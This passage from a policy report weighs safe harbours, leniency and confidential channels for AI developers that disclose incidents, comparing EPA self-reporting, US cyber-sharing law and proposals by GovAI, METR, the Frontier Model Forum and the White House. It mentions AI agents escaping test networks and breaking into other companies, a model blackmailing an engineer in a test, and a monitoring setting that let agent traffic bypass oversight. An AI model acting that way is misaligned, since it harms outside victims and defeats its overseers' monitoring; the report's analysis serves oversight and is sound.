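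The threat of inspection seems to matter a great deal. Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Stafford's *The consequences of environmental self-policing* (2007) found that sites handling hazardous waste were also more likely to report themselves if they were inspected frequently. All these companies could get the same discount, so the discount alone can't explain why only some came forward.

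### Did the companies that reported do better afterwards?

In their 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short studied 688 facilities that had disclosed violations and more than 19,000 that had not. They matched each disclosing facility with others in the same industry that had identical numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the previous two years, and compared how the two groups changed.

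| Change relative to similar facilities that did not disclose | All disclosers | Clean record | Poor record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental and other one-off toxic releases | Down 20% | Down 23% | No clear change |
| Air pollution inspections | Down 17% | Down 23% | No clear change |

Facilities with clean records therefore had fewer accidents after disclosing, and inspectors visited them less often. The published version of the study (Toffel and Short, 2011) also concludes that facilities improved after disclosing and that regulators were right to give them some relief.

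This doesn't prove that disclosure caused the improvement. A company that had just hired a better safety manager might have both disclosed an old violation and had fewer spills. The matching could account for a facility's record but not its plans. The facilities also reported their own toxic releases, though a company that had just confessed to one violation seems unlikely to have started hiding others.

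Toffel and Short found that both good and bad companies disclosed. They had expected that disclosure might separate the two, since a company with a lot to hide would not want to attract a regulator's attention. Some officials were suspicious of companies that disclosed, and a former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag", although inspections fell on average.

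In Stafford's study, by contrast, hazardous waste sites with good records got a smaller reduction in inspections than those with poor records. The two studies covered different laws and periods, so it is unclear which result would apply elsewhere.

### The law on sharing cyber-threat data

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats with each other or with the US government. The Congressional Research Service report *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that companies can't face antitrust or other liability for sharing covered by the act, and that the information is exempt from public disclosure laws. Companies must remove personal data before sharing.

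The government's automated sharing programme covers "indicators", such as the address of a malicious website or a new hacking technique. A bank can share the address an attack came from without revealing whether the attack succeeded or why the bank's defences were weak. Taking part is therefore much less demanding than reporting to the EPA, because a company can usually do it without admitting a fault.

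The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the programme had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing. The legal protection hadn't changed in that time, so it was evidently not enough to sustain the programme. But most of the indicators came from government agencies, and companies also share information through industry groups, so the figure doesn't measure how much companies shared.

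In 2022 Congress passed a separate law that requires companies in critical industries to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government had decided it needed mandatory reports to get more complete information about attacks.

The 2015 law is in force as of early December 2026 but will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Accounts conflict because it has already lapsed twice:

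| Dates | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force |
| October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 30 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap |

Congress revived the cybersecurity information-sharing law in November (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), let it lapse in January and renewed it in February (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill amends the law's expiry clause to extend it temporarily (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), and *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gives the new date. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law's protections to 2035,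 but Senator Rand Paul won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

The February renewal applied retroactively from September 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that had shared data during the first lapse were therefore protected, but they couldn't have known they would be. Cybersecurity Dive reported fears that the government was receiving less information during that lapse. Nobody appears to have published figures confirming this.

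### What would carry over to AI companies?

The aviation schemes protect individuals, whereas most of the penalties for transparency described earlier fell on companies. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears losing her licence, which the FAA can promise not to take. An AI company that reports a break-in by its agents fears bad press, lawsuits and attacks from politicians as well as fines. A regulator can waive its fines but can't prevent the rest.

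The aviation model may work better for the staff of AI companies. An engineer who leaves a test environment connected to the internet has made the kind of honest mistake that Denmark protects, and may be the first to notice it. A company doesn't need a new law to promise that it won't punish such mistakes.

For the companies themselves, the EPA's policy is the closest model, but it depends on a risk of being caught and fined that AI companies barely face in the United States. The EPA and state agencies inspect industrial sites and fine their operators, so a discount on those fines is valuable. No US agency routinely searches AI developers' logs, and the fines under California's SB 53 are trivial for a large developer. Waiving a small fine that a company will probably never have to pay gives it little reason to come forward. Europe's AI Office could offer a more valuable discount, since its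 maximum fines are far higher.

The EPA's conditions would also exclude several of the best-known AI cases of 2026. OpenAI would have lost the discount for the Medicare breach because it took at least 29 days to report it. It probably wouldn't have qualified for the Hugging Face breach either, because the victim had already announced the break-in and was investigating. Anthropic found its July break-ins through its own search and disclosed them quickly, so it would have a stronger claim to the discount, unless a regulator decided the break-ins had caused serious harm.

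The rule against repeat violations would be harder to adapt. A factory can fix a leaking tank, but a developer's next model may misbehave in the same way as its last. If a second break-in within three years earned no discount, the developers that searched their records most thoroughly would soon have little to gain from reporting what they found. Without the rule, though, a company could keep reporting the same failure instead of preventing it.

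None of these schemes gives the public a full account of which company did what. Denmark publishes anonymous annual summaries, and the 2015 cyber law keeps shared data out of public records. Toffel and Short had to use freedom of information requests to get some of their data on companies' disclosures to the EPA. Regulators and other companies can learn from the reports, but customers can't use them to choose a safer product.

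Publishing the reports without names would be a reasonable compromise in aviation. Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders and about 1,700 aircraft in 2003, so readers would struggle to identify the pilot in an anonymous report. But only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so a detailed account of an agent's break-in would often reveal the company responsible. To keep the company anonymous, an AI regulator would have to remove much more than the name, including some of the technical details that other developers need.

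## Which protected channels have been proposed for AI, and what are the objections?

Most of the channels proposed for AI would keep reports confidential or protect the outsiders who test a model, but few would protect the company whose model failed. The closest thing to a promise of leniency for companies is a White House memo of 7 December 2026. It concerns cybersecurity, and federal agencies still have to decide what to do about it.

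Critics worry that protection would let careless companies escape penalties. That depends on the kind of protection, and people often use "safe harbour" for several different kinds.

### Four kinds of protection

Suppose an AI developer runs a hacking test on a network that should be sealed. An AI agent gets out through a misconfigured server, breaks into a medical supplier and copies its customer records. The supplier doesn't notice. Two weeks later the developer finds the break-in while searching its logs. It also finds a message from January in which an engineer warned that the network wasn't sealed, and a manager's reply putting off the repair.

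Suppose too that the regulator would fine the developer $10 million and the supplier could win $2 million in damages. If the developer stays silent, there is a one-in-five chance that both will find out anyway, so silence costs it $2.4 million on average. If it reports without any protection, it pays $12 million. The law could protect it in four ways:

- **Immunity for the failure:** Nobody can fine or sue the developer over the break-in. It pays nothing, and the supplier bears its own loss.
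- **A reduced fine:** The regulator takes 75% off, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does for some companies that report their own pollution. The developer pays $2.5 million to the regulator and $2 million to the supplier.
- **A limit on evidence:** The regulator and the supplier can't use the report to prove their case. They can still use the logs and the January message if they get them another way, so the developer might pay anything from nothing to $12 million.
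- **Confidentiality:** The regulator keeps the report out of public records but can still impose the full fine. The developer avoids headlines. The supplier can sue only if somebody tells it about the break-in.

In this example the 75% discount is too small, because the developer would pay $4.5 million after reporting and expects to lose only $2.4 million by staying silent. The fine would have to fall to $400,000 for reporting to cost no more than silence. If the supplier's loss were $3 million, even waiving the whole fine would not be enough, because the developer would still pay $3 million in damages after reporting and would expect to lose $2.6 million by staying silent. A regulator that can waive only its own fines may therefore be unable to make reporting worthwhile.

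It can also raise the fine for concealment. If the fine for a concealed break-in were $30 million, silence would cost $6.4 million on average in the original example, and the 75% discount would be enough to make disclosure cheaper.

A narrow limit on evidence covers only the report, so it protects the developer's own analysis of what went wrong but still allows the January message to be used as evidence. A broad limit also covers anything that investigators find because of the report. This could exclude the message too, which comes close to immunity.

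### Leniency for companies that report

GovAI recommends pilot schemes that would give companies a safe harbour for candid, early reports. This is the only one of its seven main recommendations that would make things easier for developers. The others would have them report incidents from training, testing and internal use, preserve specified data, and plan repairs and have them checked. GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious cases and more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it.

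The main recommendation doesn't specify which of the four kinds of protection to adopt. Pilot programmes are a sensible way to choose, because there is only weak evidence that protection makes companies in other industries report more.

An earlier plan, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect companies from "legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework". On that wording, the developer in the example would still be liable for the break-in, but reporting it would not increase that liability. This comes close to removing only the legal part of the penalty for transparency.

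IAPS also suggests that, if the framework relies on voluntary commitments, developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. This would give them a reason to report even where no regulator could fine them. But a company that successfully hid an incident would appear to have acted in good faith, so it would get its deposit back too.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a safe harbour for auditors and researchers, who might otherwise fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell after a critical audit. Auditors usually have far less money than developers, so this fear could lead them to refuse to audit the riskiest systems. To keep this protection, auditors and researchers would have to follow published rules for testing, disclose flaws responsibly, avoid misusing sensitive information and obey other laws. Disputes over whether they had done so could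 be settled afterwards.

The same paper is much more cautious about protecting developers. It argues that a liability shield is most justified when users knowingly misuse a model in a way that even best practice could not plausibly have prevented. The developer in the example would not qualify, because the agent got out through the developer's own server. The paper says a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would give companies "something for nothing".

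### Assessors who work inside the company

Misbehaviour in training or internal use is hard to expose because outsiders can't see it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators the kind of access a developer's own risk staff have. The evaluators would usually work in the developer's offices, where they could test its systems, question its staff and read its internal records.

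METR piloted the idea in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. An outsider with only a customer's access could hardly have discovered this.

The second such assessment, the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, lasted six days instead of the planned two, but the evaluators still couldn't question the model involved. Since then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

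Charnock and colleagues list four options for what the public would learn: nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report. In the example, a statement would leave out the break-in, and a summary might include it but leave out the January warning. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control so that the developer could not cut findings just because they were unflattering. The evaluator would also state whether any cuts affected the conclusions.

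Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body. The worst could eventually go to a government if the company's own procedures failed.

A quarterly report would work somewhat like the deadline an outside researcher sets for a software vendor, because someone other than the company would know about the failure and have a date for publishing it. But the developer decides whether to give the evaluators access, at least while the arrangement is voluntary.

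Access also carries a legal risk. Once a company shares incident reports or board minutes with evaluators, a court or regulator may be able to demand them. The Federal Trade Commission's planned request to METR makes this a practical concern. Confidentiality clauses would not solve the problem, because a subpoena overrides a contract.

### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed in March 2025 to share three types of information: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how they share it.

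The agreement protects members by allowing recipients to use the information only for safety or security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing tests or preparing for incidents. Using a rival's jailbreak report in a sales pitch is not among the permitted uses. The Forum also designed the system to comply with antitrust law.

The Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no examples or figures. The public learns almost nothing about any particular company this way, and xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek aren't members.

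The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. It therefore wants near misses to be reported mainly through voluntary channels, whereas GovAI wants to make reporting them compulsory. The Forum worries that broad duties would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. Grouping incidents by cause, as suggested earlier for public reports, would reduce that risk. The Forum also represents companies that would have to report.

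TheNote reports that more than 120 organisations back a proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under the proposal, developers, cloud providers and operators of critical infrastructure would report unauthorised access, data breaches and cases where an agent kept probing a target after suspicion arose.

TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* lists the proposed deadlines. In the example, the developer would have to do the following:

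1. Tell the medical supplier immediately.
2. Tell exposed customers within 72 hours.
3. Send the exchange a confidential report within four business days.
4. Publish preliminary findings within 30 days.
5. Report on its repairs within 90 days.

The public would learn far more from this than from the Forum. But unlike NASA's aviation scheme, SAFE offers no legal safe harbour and has no independent body to hold the reports. A developer writing a confidential report would know that the supplier's lawyers could ask a court for it.

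### The White House recommendation and memo

In November 2026 the White House's task force on AI recommended that agencies limit regulatory liability for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. It also wanted agencies to give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, and to reduce overlapping reporting rules. These details come from Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), which summarises an account by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

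Some accounts describe AI companies as the beneficiaries instead. Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, presents the recommendation as leniency for companies whose own models carry out attacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes it as covering companies that report incidents.

The task force's earlier discussions support the think tank's account, which is more specific. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) describes a discussion of how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks. According to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), those sectors were banking, energy and emergency services, and standards for AI developers were a separate topic at the same meeting. The task force was apparently thinking mainly about the victims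 of attacks.

The memo that followed has broader wording. It orders agencies to review their policies on "cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents, and reporting" and to encourage voluntary sharing, as quoted in Geller (2026), *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. It neither names AI developers nor excludes them, so a developer whose agent had broken into another company could argue that it was reporting a cybersecurity incident.

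A company can also be both attacker and victim in the same incident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was responsible for one intrusion and suffered another, on its own server.

The White House therefore probably designed the policy for companies under attack, but the quoted order appears loose enough for agencies to include AI developers. Developers can't safely rely on the policy until an agency explicitly includes them.

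The memo gives agencies 12 months to act, according to Stan (2026) in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, whereas the recommendation used 12 months as the minimum period of leniency for companies. Stan adds that companies must still fix the flaws they report, and that the memo also covers incidents no law requires them to disclose. 정 (2026) specifies in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, a South Korean news report, that the company's report must aim to repair or prevent harm.

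Even a generous version of such a channel would exclude much of what AI companies know. A model blackmailing an engineer in a test is not a cybersecurity incident, and agencies may not regard a jailbreak as a vulnerability. Federal agencies also cannot waive the claims of state attorneys general, European regulators or private plaintiffs, who brought or plan much of the legal action described earlier.

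The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Who reports | To whom | What it protects | What it excludes | What the public learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GovAI's pilots | Developers | Regulators | Companies that report early and candidly | By implication, late or evasive reports | Main recommendations require sharing lessons with the industry, not the public |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Auditors and researchers | The developer, and others through responsible disclosure | Testers, from lawsuits and account suspensions | Misuse of sensitive information and other unlawful conduct | Summaries or redacted audit reports |
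| Embedded assessments | Evaluators inside the company | The company, its board and the public | Sensitive information, through narrow redactions | Redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Each other | Shared information, through limits on its use | Information outside the three agreed types | General updates |
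| SAFE | Developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators | Those affected, then the exchange | Confidentiality of the first report | Any legal safe harbour | Preliminary findings after 30 days |
| White House memo | Companies and individuals | Federal agencies and industry | Possibly some legal liability | Relief from the duty to fix flaws | No known duty to publish |

The public would learn most from embedded assessments and SAFE, but neither offers the developer much legal protection. GovAI's pilots and the memo might protect the developer, but it could probably benefit from either without telling the public anything.

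### Would protection excuse negligence?

Full immunity would protect the developer in the example even though a manager ignored a warning. It would also give other developers less reason to seal their networks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harm as the backstop to other duties, with no blanket safe harbour.

In the United States, immunity might also settle whether AI companies are legally responsible for hacks by their agents, which courts have barely considered. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that experts and policymakers want companies to face consequences for these hacks, but that existing law may be unclear. Lawmakers and lawyers are debating whether to use the main federal hacking law, the Federal Trade Commission's powers or new legislation.

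Supporters of protection can reply that a law could exclude gross negligence, as Denmark's aviation law does. This deals with the unfairness, but the developer in the example knows about the January message, so it can't be sure of protection and may say nothing. The exclusion would then discourage reports of the failures a regulator most needs to hear about.

A reduced fine handles such cases better. The regulator could give a careless company a smaller discount than a careful one but still make reporting cheaper than concealment.

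### Would victims lose evidence?

If the law bars the medical supplier from using the developer's report, the supplier may struggle to prove that the developer knew its network was unsafe. The supplier can get the developer's messages and logs only through a lawsuit.

The reply is that a law can protect the developer's analysis without protecting the underlying facts. The law could require the developer to notify the supplier, preserve the logs and hand them over under a court order. GovAI's recommendation on preserving data and SAFE's list of evidence would both help. According to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, the list includes prompts, records of what the agent did, its permissions and any human approvals. Better tracing of agents would help victims such as Hugging Face find out whose agent attacked them.

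Under these conditions, the supplier would be better off than if the developer had stayed silent, which would have left it only a one-in-five chance of learning about the break-in. It would be worse off only if the developer would have reported without protection. Anthropic reported without protection in July 2026, so the objection is partly right about a scheme that protects every report. A narrow limit on evidence would harm such victims much less than immunity would.

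### Would facts disappear into government files?

A confidential channel could replace some of the public disclosures companies now make. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of their incidents without legal protection. If a company could get leniency for reporting privately but not for publishing, its lawyers would prefer the private report. Researchers, customers and other developers might then learn less, even if the regulator learned more.

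CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* argues that a confidential reporting scheme for AI will succeed only if the reports produce public lessons. The pilot who wrote it once reported himself to NASA for straying into restricted airspace. NASA publishes lessons from such reports anonymously, which is harder to do in AI because there are so few developers.

The law could instead protect companies only if they publish. A company would give the regulator a full report immediately and publish a summary within a set period, such as 30 days, naming itself but leaving out details that would help attackers. This would answer most of the objection, but it would also bring back the bad publicity that companies fear, because no legal protection can inform the public about a company's failure and also spare its reputation.

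### The case for compulsory disclosure without leniency

Governments could require these reports and offer nothing in return. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator could inspect their records much more easily than the FAA could watch every pilot. If every developer had to disclose, the most candid one would also stand out less.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would treat frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, like civil nuclear power and aviation, and require incident reports by law. But it covers incidents after deployment, while the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's victims happened during tests. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face case to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan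 introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on transparency, independent evaluation and reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's *AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that voluntary schemes are fragmented and prone to underreporting, because companies have competitive and legal reasons to stay quiet. It proposes making reports compulsory while keeping confidentiality protections, a combination already used in Danish aviation.

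The main weakness of mandatory disclosure alone is that it can discourage companies from looking for failures, as in the worked example earlier. A government that relied on it would also have to require companies to test for failures, and set fines high enough to matter to a large developer.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if regulators expect a full explanation at once, and Anthropic did have to withdraw its first explanation of its break-ins. A regulator could ask for the basic facts within days and the causes later, without penalising honest corrections.

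### Reporting by the calendar

Many existing duties, such as publishing a transparency report under California's SB 53, apply when a company releases a model. They may never apply to a model that the company uses only internally or abandons because of bad test results. According to Arnold and Llerena, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach was unreleased.

Tying safety checks to a release also creates time pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework under which a US government centre must test each frontier model before release. If the centre doesn't finish by a deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, so the requirement is effective only if the centre has enough staff to finish on time.

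Every large developer could publish a report on the same day each quarter, listing how many test and internal runs it had searched for incidents, which incidents it had found, what caused them and which problems remained unfixed. Journalists could then compare the reports instead of singling out whichever company had published first. Microsoft's monthly list of software flaws shows how such reports can become routine.

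A reporting calendar would also make it easier to interpret a lack of published findings. Readers could see from the reports whether a company had searched 200,000 runs and found nothing or had searched none, provided that someone could check the figures.

Parts of this are already in law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public can't request these summaries. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois will require an independent audit every year. Their proposal for quarterly public reports goes further than either law.

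Companies could still search carelessly for problems or fill a quarterly report with trivia. Urgent incidents would need their own deadlines, because a medical supplier can't wait three months to hear that an agent has copied its records. Quarterly reports are better suited to near misses, failed tests and misbehaviour inside the company, which seldom have a victim who could complain.
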